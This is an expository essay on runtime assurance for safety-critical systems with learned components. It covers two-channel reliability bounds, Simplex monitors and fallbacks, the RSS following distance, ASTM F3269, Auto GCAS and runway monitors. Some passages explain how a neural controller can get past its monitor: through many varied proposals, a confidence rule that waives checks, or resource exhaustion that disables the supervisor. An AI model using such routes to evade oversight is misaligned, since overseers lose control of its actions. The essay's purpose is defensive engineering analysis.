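Redundancy looks like a cheaper answer, but its benefit depends on whether the redundant parts fail independently. Airliners carry duplicate hardware because two well-separated pumps seldom break at the same time. Similarly, a manufacturer might commission three versions of a program from three teams and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion runs, and the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the chance of failure in any given hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

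John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that program versions fail independently in 1986. They obtained 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions were good, failing on average on seven in 10,000 inputs. At that rate, if failures were independent, two or more versions would have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that there were many more coincident failures than that, and that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers later confirmed the result.

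Two programs can fail on the same inputs without copying or a shared mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together once in a million. But if they are independent only among the hard inputs, both fail on a hundredth of those, which is once in 10,000 inputs, or a hundred times as often. Two pedestrian detectors from different teams would face the same difficulty on a dark, wet road.

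Different versions still help. Airbus's flight-control computers use them and had a very good record when Littlewood and a colleague reviewed the evidence in 2012. But nobody can give a figure for how much they help in a particular system, because an experiment could run for a hundred years and still miss a coincident failure that occurs once every ten million hours.

### A channel that may be perfect

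Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor on its own. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and its designers had to show only that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The backup is a simple hard-wired circuit. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, used this arrangement to avoid the problem of dependence. They call the two systems channels and ask a different question about each.

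They define p_A as the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B as the probability that the simple channel, B, contains any fault that could ever make it fail when needed. They call a channel without such a fault "perfect", even if it departs from its specification in ways that aren't dangerous.

The system fails only if both channels fail. If B is perfect, that can't happen. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. The system's failure probability is therefore at most the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect:

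P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The two probabilities can be multiplied here, although this wasn't valid for Knight and Leveson's programs. Two ordinary programs are both more likely to fail on a hard demand. But whether B contains a fault was settled when its designers finished it and doesn't depend on the demand. Once the two probabilities are known, A's failure on a particular demand gives no information about whether B is perfect.

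If p_A is 10⁻⁴ and p_B is 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻⁷, or one failure in ten million demands. Testers can support the figure for A with about 30,000 representative demands and no failures, while testing the whole system to 10⁻⁷ would take about 30 million. The other factor of 1,000 comes from analysing B. A p_B of 10⁻³ means, roughly, that if engineers built and checked a thousand such channels in the same way, one would have a fault. The evidence for this figure is a formal specification, a proof that the code meets the specification, and tests without a failure. If any test finds a fault, the claim no longer holds and the engineers have to replace the channel. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible.

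The assessors won't know either probability exactly, so they also need to combine their doubts. A later result by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo gives a rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident in each of the two figures above can be 90% confident in the bound of 10⁻⁷.

Littlewood and Rushby also use perfection to explain what DO-178C's objectives are for. Reviews, requirements tracing and coverage analysis give reasons to believe that the software contains no faults, though they don't measure its failure rate. On that reading, the objectives work best on a program small enough for such a belief to be reasonable.

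The derivation doesn't depend on how A works, so A can be a neural network. The testers still need each kind of demand to occur as often in the tests as it does in service, and they need a reliable way to tell whether A responded correctly. For a system that runs continuously, such as a flight controller, engineers use a monitor that can take control away from it. The bound is then A's failure rate per hour multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Aviation guidelines already allow something similar, in which a level A function consists of a level C controller with a level A monitor.

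### Doubts that both channels share

The product of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ assumes that nothing can defeat both channels at once. A mistake in the safety requirements could, since both teams work from them. So could a broken sensor that feeds both. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may also wonder whether its developers misunderstood the problem, and then whether B's developers did too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into one number, C, and assume that the system certainly fails if they are justified:

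P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors use. With that value, the example gives about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁷. The simple channel then makes the system about ten times safer than A alone, rather than a thousand times, and improving either channel further would barely help. They admit that this may be too pessimistic, since it combines real common faults with doubts that only link the assessors' two estimates. They think the shared term can be much smaller for a monitor that checks properties very different from the controller's own requirements.

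In February 2005, two of an Airbus A340's four engines stopped over Europe on a flight from Hong Kong to London. The tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft used whichever it judged healthier, but the one it chose couldn't send out its commands. A separate device watched for low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed, and by its own test they hadn't. The crew noticed the problem and landed in Amsterdam. A flawless low-fuel monitor would have made no difference, because the pump control and the warning shared a fault in the rule for judging the computers' health.

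### Alarms when nothing is wrong

Littlewood and Rushby think the A340's designers probably muted the low-fuel device to avoid false alarms. A second channel always brings that risk, because it can act when it shouldn't and the main channel can't stop it. The multiplication reduces only the chance that both channels fail to act in an emergency.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm sets off. An unneeded reactor shutdown costs money, and an unneeded fuel warning sends the pilots to a checklist. In May 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 went through a series of stalls, and a monitor correctly detected roll rates above 40 degrees per second. Its designers had classed such readings as impossible and therefore as a sign of faulty electronics, so the monitor reset the system, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were fighting to recover. The monitor did what its specification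 required, so a proof of its code would not have revealed the problem.

Littlewood and Rushby estimate that a probability of imperfection of 10⁻³ is low enough for a monitor's main job of catching failures. Where a false alarm is dangerous, that probability may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, unless failure-free tests show that false alarms would be rare even in a faulty monitor. False alarms are dangerous for the braking rule, since a car that brakes fully on a motorway for no reason may cause a crash.

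### Bloomfield and Rushby on AI systems

Rushby has since worked with Robin Bloomfield, a British safety engineer, on how to argue that a whole system is safe. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter form of safety case in which each step of the argument should be deductive. Each claim must follow if its supporting evidence holds, and engineers must collect more evidence wherever the claim doesn't follow.

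In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby applied this outlook to machine learning. Developers of critical components have traditionally needed to understand their behaviour almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned components. They therefore want designers to trust the learned part as little as possible and to surround it with simpler guards, some of them conventional components with strong assurance. They contrast this approach with efforts to make the model itself trustworthy. They took the same position in a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*.

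Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems will need some direct assurance of the learned part as well as a guard. A guard for a self-driving car has to know where the other road users are, and it usually needs machine learning to locate them. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses someone once in 10,000 encounters and the braking rule takes its distances from the same detector. Even if engineers prove the rule correct, the car will still fail to brake once in 10,000 encounters, because each miss affects both the main system and the guard and so counts toward the shared term C. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest ways to reduce this dependence, such as using different kinds of sensor and model for the guard, or a separate check for each narrow set of driving conditions.

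## How a monitor and verified fallback supervise a learned controller

The Simplex architecture is a standard form in control engineering of the guard that Bloomfield and Rushby want around a learned component. The computer scientist Lui Sha and three colleagues described it in 1998, and Sha explained the reasoning in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has the same parts as runtime assurance: a complex controller, a monitor and a verified fallback. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, described Simplex as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other.

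Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. A programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. A checker then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that a person could take the fast program's place.

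A flight controller is harder to check, because nobody can tell whether a single rudder command is the right one. Simplex therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the aircraft safe after the command. If so, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. A neural network that circled at a safe height and never headed for its destination would pass every check, so the monitor protects the people on board but does not ensure that the network completes the flight.

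### The recoverable set

A machine's state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit at that moment. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from researchers at the US Air Force and several universities, gives the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible, but no controller can prevent the crash.

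The monitor needs a stricter category. A state is recoverable if, once the fallback takes over there, every later state is admissible. Let A be the admissible states and φ(t, x) the state that the machine reaches t seconds after the fallback takes over in state x. The recoverable set is then

R = { x : φ(t, x) is in A for every t ≥ 0 }

For the car and the wall, x consists of the distance d and the speed v. If the fallback brakes at b metres per second squared, the car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the state is recoverable when d ≥ v²/(2b). At 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres if b = 8, but 50 metres if worn brakes reduce b to 4. The recoverable set therefore depends on the fallback as well as the hazard, and a stronger fallback lets the learned controller operate in more states.

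In the wall example, one line of algebra gives the whole set. For more complicated machines, engineers can look for a mathematical proof in advance. Yang, Islam and colleagues do this with barrier certificates, which are functions that prove a system can't leave a given region. These calculations become very hard when the state has many variables, and they often find a region much smaller than the true one.

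The alternative is to simulate the fallback during operation. The monitor predicts where the fallback would take the machine over the next few seconds. It checks that every predicted state is admissible and that the last one belongs to a backup set, a small group of states known to be safe indefinitely. The backup set could be standing still in a suitable place for a car, a holding circle for an aeroplane, or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues note that the prediction is less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

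Simulation can remove the need to verify the fallback in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks each of the fallback's plans before relying on it. If a new plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. The fallback can be a neural network. In one case study, networks provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands. The proof covers the checker and its model of the aircraft.

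### A safe following distance

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 2017. One of them gives the distance a car must keep from the car in front, so that it can stop in time if that car brakes hard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed the rules as a common standard for assuring self-driving cars. The distance is

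d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The response time ρ is the longest the rear car may take to start braking, a is its maximum acceleration, and b_min is the least braking it can be relied on to apply. The front car's hardest braking is b_max.

In this example, two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, and the braking is 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and 8 for the front car.

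1. During the response time the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres at its original speed.
2. In the worst case it is also accelerating, which adds ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 metres.
3. It is now moving at 21 metres per second and needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop.
4. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres, which the rear car can subtract.

The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, explains the second step. The rules don't restrict the car's behaviour during the response time, so the formula must cover the worst case, in which the car accelerates as hard as it physically can.

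At any greater distance the car may accelerate or brake freely. When the gap is too short, it must carry out a fixed "proper response" and brake at 4 or harder, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes in its formal verification of the rules. The formula defines a recoverable set, and the proper response is the fallback. Neither depends on how the car chooses its actions when the gap is long enough, so a neural network can choose them.

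The guarantee covers only the rear car's behavior. According to *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022), the goal is that the car will not cause an accident, which is weaker than never being involved in one. A car that brakes as the rule requires may still be hit from behind.

The guarantee also depends on physical assumptions that can be wrong. If the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the distance it needs rises from 40.4 to 58.8 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) found a gap in the formula itself, which a proof that the software computes the formula correctly would not have revealed. The formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, but if the rear car is faster and has better brakes, the cars can touch while both are still moving. For example, suppose a car travelling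 at 30 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared follows a loaded lorry travelling at 20 that can brake at 4. With the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives 25.3 metres, but the car needs 26.9 to avoid touching the lorry before they stop.

### One cycle of the monitor

With the following distance as its safety rule, a Simplex monitor that runs ten times a second would go through these steps.

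1. **Estimate the state.** The sensors report that both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 42 metres apart.
2. **Receive the proposed action.** The neural network wants to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared.
3. **Predict the result.** The monitor calculates the state a tenth of a second later, on the worst assumption that the front car starts to brake at 8. The gap would be 41.95 metres, the rear car's speed 20.2 and the front car's 19.2.
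4. **Check that the fallback could still cope.** For those speeds the rule requires 43.5 metres, so the predicted state lies outside the recoverable set.
5. **Pass or switch.** The monitor rejects the command and the fallback brakes. The present gap of 42 metres is still enough for the fallback to work. If the network had proposed slowing down at 1 metre per second squared, the rule would have required 41.8 metres, and the command would have gone ahead.
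6. **Return control.** When the gap is long enough again, the network resumes driving.

Some designs use a margin instead of a prediction. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the recoverable set by the maximum distance the state could move in one time step and switches to the fallback as soon as the state leaves the smaller set.

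If the network regains control as soon as the gap reaches the required distance, it may close the gap at once and trigger the fallback again, so that control switches back and forth several times a second. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched designs, which return control as soon as the state is safe, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition. In the car, this condition could be a gap ten metres longer than the rule requires.

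Sha writes that engineers must also verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, and that both run on time. Otherwise, a network that fills the memory or keeps the processor busy could disable its supervisor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so a failure of a shared operating system would need a separate remedy.

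### Switching, filtering and shielding

Simplex replaces the learned controller's command entirely. A safety filter changes the command as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter picks the command closest to the proposed one, subject to the condition

rate of change of h ≥ −γ·h

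where γ is a constant that the designers choose. Far from the edge h is large, and the condition allows it to fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so the machine can't cross.

For the car and the wall, h can be the distance left after an emergency stop, d − v²/2b. The condition then limits acceleration to at most b·(γh/v − 1). At 20 metres per second, with b = 8 and γ = 1 per second, the filter behaves as follows.

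| Distance to the wall | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 25 m | 2 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² (half braking) |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² (full braking) |

A switching monitor would not intervene until just before 25 metres, and would then brake fully. The filter starts earlier and increases its intervention gradually, so the ride is smoother. However, the engineers need a suitable h, and the computer usually has to solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle.

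*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a simpler variant on a modified F-16 with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The system blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit, until it fully replaces the pilot's command. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits on g-force, altitude and area even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A human flew all of these tests. The method doesn't depend on how the commands are produced, so the result should carry over to a neural network, but a network might give stranger commands than a test pilot would.

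Shielding comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It suits systems that designers can describe with a finite number of states. Consider a delivery robot on a grid that uses one unit of battery per turn, whether it moves or waits, and must always be able to reach its charger. A computer lists the permitted moves in advance for every combination of position and charge. If the robot is four squares from the charger with five units left, it may wait or move closer. With four units left, it may only move closer. The shield blocks every other move. It can also do this during training, so the robot can learn without running out of battery before it reaches the charger.

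### The ASTM F3269 standard

Aviation already has an industry standard for runtime assurance, F3269. ASTM, an American standards body, first approved it for drones in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, presents runtime assurance as an alternative or addition to design-time assurance for any "complex function" that hasn't gone through accepted processes such as DO-178C. The complex function may be a neural network, an off-the-shelf component without development records, or a human.

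Four other parts surround the complex function. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor detects misbehaviour, a switch selects whose output goes to the aircraft, and one or more recovery functions act as fallbacks. The main requirements on the designer are these:

- Develop these parts to the assurance level that the safety assessment demands.
- Measure every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and allow for it.
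- Set the bounds that keep the aircraft safe, and a tighter threshold at which a recovery function takes over.
- Make sure that switching doesn't itself disturb the aircraft dangerously.
- Detect and handle failures of the monitor, the switch and the other supervising parts.
- Work out the system's coverage, and use the system only within it.

Coverage is the set of conditions in which both a working monitor and a working recovery function exist:

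coverage = (conditions covered by any monitor) ∩ (conditions covered by any recovery function)

Runtime assurance also limits the operational design domain. If a drone's monitor can detect a dangerous descent in winds of up to 20 metres per second, but its fallback holding pattern is safe only up to 15, the network may fly the drone only in winds of up to 15 metres per second, however well it performs in stronger winds.

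The standard moves the burden of evidence to another part of the system, as proposed in premise 4 of the argument from certification, but doesn't reduce it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the supervising parts need the same assurance level as the function they protect, which is practical only if they are much simpler than the controller. The group included people from the FAA and Boeing, but F3269 is a voluntary practice, and according to its text, no accepted formal guidance existed at the time for certifying commercial drones that contain complex functions.

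### Retraining without a new safety argument

Manufacturers of learned components want to retrain them often, and runtime assurance seems to allow it because the safety argument rests on the monitor and fallback and doesn't depend on the network's weights. Hobbs and colleagues therefore write that engineers don't need to repeat the verification when they change the main controller. ASTM more cautiously describes upgrades that "minimize subsequent modifications" to the approval. The FDA's change control plans for medical software also allow retraining, but each new version has to pass agreed tests first. Under runtime assurance, a new version would need no new safety evidence, although the manufacturer would still want to know whether it works well.

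*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) states precise conditions for this promise to hold and shows that a common way of building monitors violates them. Many monitors test each proposed action separately, using a method such as a simulation or a second neural network. Designers calibrate the test to wrongly admit an unsafe action at most 5% of the time.

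Modern planners don't make just one proposal, however. They generate many candidates, or try again after a rejection. In a situation where every candidate is unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of ten gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

If a monitor misses each unsafe proposal with probability 0.05 and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 0.92 after fifty tries. If the errors aren't independent, the probability for ten tries can lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.50. Varied and repeated proposals are enough to get past the monitor, even if the network wasn't trained to defeat it. A retrained network that produces more varied proposals would weaken the monitor, even if the monitor hadn't changed.

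The repair is to certify the whole set of allowed actions. Before each decision the monitor works out a set S of actions that it will allow, and its designers limit the probability that S contains any unsafe action. If V(x) is the set of actions that really are safe in state x, then for any network whatever

P(an unsafe proposal goes ahead) ≤ P(S is not contained in V(x))

In the following-distance example, with a gap of 42 metres, the monitor would allow any command that slows the car by at least 0.7 metres per second squared. Whether that limit is correct doesn't depend on how many commands the network proposes. Wan and colleagues also prove the converse, that a bound on unsafe proposals can hold for every possible network only if the monitor's whole set of allowed commands is sound to the same degree.

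Three further conditions apply. The network must have no way to reach the brakes or controls except through the monitor. It must not be able to loosen the check, for instance through a rule that waives it when the network reports high confidence, since a badly trained network could report high confidence every time. And the fallback must work whenever the monitor calls on it. If all this holds, the probability that the system breaks its safety limits at any time during a run is at most

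Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the range the monitor allows for. Σε is the sum, over all decisions, of the probability that the monitor miscalculates the allowed set, and η is the remaining doubt about the fallback and the safety proof. A monitor that uses fixed arithmetic, like the following-distance formula, can bring every ε to zero. This matters because a monitor that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so aviation's one-in-a-billion target would allow each one an error probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

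The remaining risk is mostly Γ, the risk in estimating the state, which is easy to underestimate. Wan and colleagues note that if a monitor tracks 13 quantities and gives each its own 95% range, all 13 ranges contain the true values only 51% of the time when the errors are independent. If the estimate comes from a neural network that reads camera images, testing can't establish that Γ is anywhere near as low as one in a billion, for the same reason that it can't for any other complex component. Retraining that network also changes the monitor's inputs, so the manufacturer has to repeat this part of the safety argument. The promise of retraining without repeating the safety argument therefore applies only to the network that chooses the actions.

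### A monitor that can't see clearly

Better algorithms can't fully make up for poor sensors. Suppose a car approaches a dark stretch of road that may be clear or may have a pedestrian in dark clothing on it. Driving on is safe in one situation and unsafe in the other, and the camera images are often much the same. Wan and colleagues prove that every monitor in this position obeys

α + β + δ ≥ 1

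Here α is the probability that the monitor allows an unsafe action when the pedestrian is there, and β is the probability that it does not let the car drive on when the road is clear. A monitor needs a small α to be reliable and a small β to be useful. The number δ measures how well the sensors can tell the two situations apart, from 0 if both produce identical data to 1 if the data always differ.

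The proof is short. When the pedestrian is there, the monitor may allow the car to drive on with probability at most α. The sensor data from a clear road differ from the data with a pedestrian only to the degree δ, and the monitor has nothing else to go on, so on a clear road it can allow the car to drive on with probability at most α + δ. Since it does so with probability 1 − β, it follows that 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which is the same inequality. If the designers insist on α = 0.01, the result is:

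| How well the sensors separate the situations (δ) | Least share of clear roads on which the monitor must stop the car (β) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.99 or more | No forced refusals |

The limit applies equally to neural and symbolic monitors. Even a perfectly verified rule must either miss pedestrians or stop on empty roads if it works from poor images.

Designers can avoid the dilemma in several ways. They can fit better sensors, such as a thermal camera, which raises δ. They can rule out the dangerous situation, for example by keeping the car on fenced roads closed to pedestrians. They can also choose an action that is safe in both situations, such as slowing down until the headlights show enough road to stop in. If no such action exists, the fallback takes over. All of these require the monitor to track its own uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues, who build their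 scheme for AI-controlled machines around a Simplex layer, want components to report "unknown" or "degraded" explicitly when their assumptions fail. A detector that reports an empty road whenever its reading is uncertain hides that uncertainty from the monitor.

Premise 4 therefore depends on how well the monitor can detect the hazard. It is easiest to defend where simple, reliable instruments can measure the hazard, as with altitude or speed, and hardest where a learned detector has to find it.

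### Interventions that nobody needed

Even with perfect sensors, a cautious rule can make the fallback brake when a collision is unlikely. The following-distance rule assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car accelerates and then brakes gently, which rarely happens. The resulting gap is 40.4 metres, or two seconds. In dense traffic other cars will keep moving into it, and the fallback will brake each time.

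The designers can shorten the distance by assuming more of the rear car's brakes:

| Braking the rear car can be relied on to apply | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| 4 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |

But the rule does not ensure safety when the assumption is false. Six metres per second squared may be reasonable on dry tarmac but far too high on a wet road. A monitor with data on the road's grip could use a different figure for each surface, though it would then depend on one more sensor.

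False readings add to the problem. If one check in 100,000 wrongly reports a danger, and the monitor runs ten times a second, the fallback takes over about once every three hours of driving. F3269 recommends that designers "should" set a threshold for the acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching, whereas most of its safety provisions use the binding word "shall". Hobbs and colleagues include freedom from nuisance interventions among the properties that a runtime assurance system needs, and discuss whether users should be able to turn the system off. A pilot who has learned to expect false alarms has a good reason to turn it off, which removes the protection.

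Singletary and colleagues built their blending system because conservative interventions can prevent an aircraft from finishing its task. Other researchers let the two controllers cooperate. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), an earlier design called Neural Simplex passes some information from the safe controller to the complex one, which reduces unnecessary takeovers but works only for low-level control. *Synergistic Simplex* extends the cooperation to perception. In a car, the safety channel could send the network data about an obstacle it missed, so that the network slows the car early enough that the fallback doesn't have to brake. Engineers must then ensure that information flows only in ways that can't corrupt the safety channel.

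A better learned controller also reduces use of the fallback. In Wan and colleagues' analysis, the network doesn't affect the safety bound, but it determines how often its proposals fall within the allowed set. A car with a poor network would spend much of its time on the fallback, and might be safe but useless. F3269 warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

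### Systems with nowhere safe to go

The definition of the recoverable set requires the fallback to keep the machine safe indefinitely. A delivery robot can meet this requirement by stopping, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air, and a holding circle is safe only while the fuel lasts. Engineers can instead guarantee safety for a limited time, a variant that Hobbs and colleagues mention. A fallback guaranteed for twenty minutes gives a pilot or ground controller that long to find a better solution, provided one of them is available. F3269 allows a human to serve as a recovery function.

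Stopping is not always safe for a car either. It usually is at the side of a quiet street, but it may be the most dangerous option in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing. A proof that the car will stop without hitting anything in front of it does not cover a lorry behind it or an approaching train. The designers can add more fallbacks, such as driving slowly to the hard shoulder, and F3269 requires a priority scheme when there are several. But each addition makes the fallback more complicated. To drive to the shoulder, the car must find it and detect what is on it, so the fallback starts to resemble the learned controller and lose the simplicity that was supposed to make it easy to verify.

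The definition of a safe outcome also depends on who is on board. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a study by the German Aerospace Center of cargo drones that fly over thinly populated land. If a drone leaves its permitted area, the monitor ends the flight so that the drone comes down before it reaches people. Losing the aircraft is acceptable in this case, but it would not be for an airliner carrying passengers.

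Some learned components have no physical state to protect. If a hospital let the bleeding detector decide which scans nobody needs to read, a monitor would have to check whether each patient was free of bleeding, which is the question the detector was built to answer. No simpler measurement would answer it, and the only fallback is a radiologist who reads the scan. Runtime assurance works when checking an action is much easier than choosing one. That is the case for keeping an aircraft above the ground or a car behind another car, but not for most diagnoses.

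## Monitors and fallbacks in aircraft, cars and insulin pumps

Fighter aircraft, insulin pumps and cars already have monitors and fallbacks, and researchers have also tried them with neural networks. The system with the best record in service supervises human pilots. The evidence for using them with learned components so far comes mostly from simulations, short trials and company announcements.

### The fighter that pulls up by itself

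In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft radioed the student to recover. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over around the instructor's third call. It rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

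Auto GCAS uses the simulation method for finding recoverable states. The computer keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the path meets the buffered terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre, and it hands back control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. This manoeuvre is the F-16's only fallback. The designers could have had the system calculate the best escape for each situation, but a fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify in advance, needs less computing in flight and matches what pilots are taught.

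The designers put avoiding harm first, avoiding interference second and preventing collisions third. To avoid harm, the system stays off during aerial refuelling, at very low speed and whenever a subsystem it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for example, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. To avoid interference, it stays off during landings. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

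The limit on unneeded activations came from a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured each recovery by the time left before the pilot had to pull up, where zero means that the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They settled on 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that isn't a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. The student's aircraft was falling at more than 900 feet per second, so 1.5 seconds corresponded to more than 1,350 feet of height.

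Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the system depended on avoiding nuisance activations, on a manoeuvre that matched what pilots preferred to do, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. One pilot told them that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

In tests of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) that ended in 2010, the U.S. Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. By the formula for failure-free testing, this supports a failure rate of at most about one in 560 recoveries, with 95% confidence. That would be a poor rate for a flight control system, but Auto GCAS acts only after the pilot has failed to. Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses, according to Weber, who writes for the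 Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

AFRL credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. That count doesn't include the times the system pulled up for no reason or failed to pull up when it should have. The order of the requirements also guarantees some failures to pull up. If a pilot passes out just after the navigation system fails, the aircraft won't pull up automatically, because the designers judged an automatic manoeuvre based on bad data to be worse than none.

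A light aircraft can't outclimb a steep mountainside with a 5g pull, so experimental versions for small drones and less powerful aircraft choose among three or more manoeuvres. A related system for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine. Research for the FAA found that small civil aircraft could use the idea through their existing certified autopilots, provided that regulators can limit both unsafe behaviour and nuisance activations.

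### A badly trained network on the runway

A research team led by Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace built the same kind of supervision around a neural network. The network looked at camera images of a runway or taxiway and estimated how far the aircraft was from the centre line, so that the steering could correct it. The team had to keep the aircraft on the paved surface and, as a secondary aim, avoid stopping it unnecessarily. The design followed the 2017 version of the ASTM standard for runtime assurance. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's sideways position without a neural network:

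- A GPS monitor adds up the velocity that the satellite signal reports. The system prefers this estimate.
- A vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and also corrects the GPS estimate.
- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best recent estimate of the other two. The system uses it only when both are unavailable.

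The inertial monitor is a last resort because its errors grow with the square of time. If the accelerometer is wrong by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the position estimate is off by half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

A selector picks the monitor with the most confident estimate, and a contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow or halt. A slower aircraft needs less room to stop. An aircraft that taxis at 10 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres. If it is pointing five degrees off the centre line, it drifts 2.2 metres sideways in that distance. At 5 metres per second, it stops in just over 6 metres and drifts about half a metre. Slowing also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty. A fourth monitor checks whether the current images resemble the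 training data and helps decide when the aircraft may resume after slowing or stopping. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

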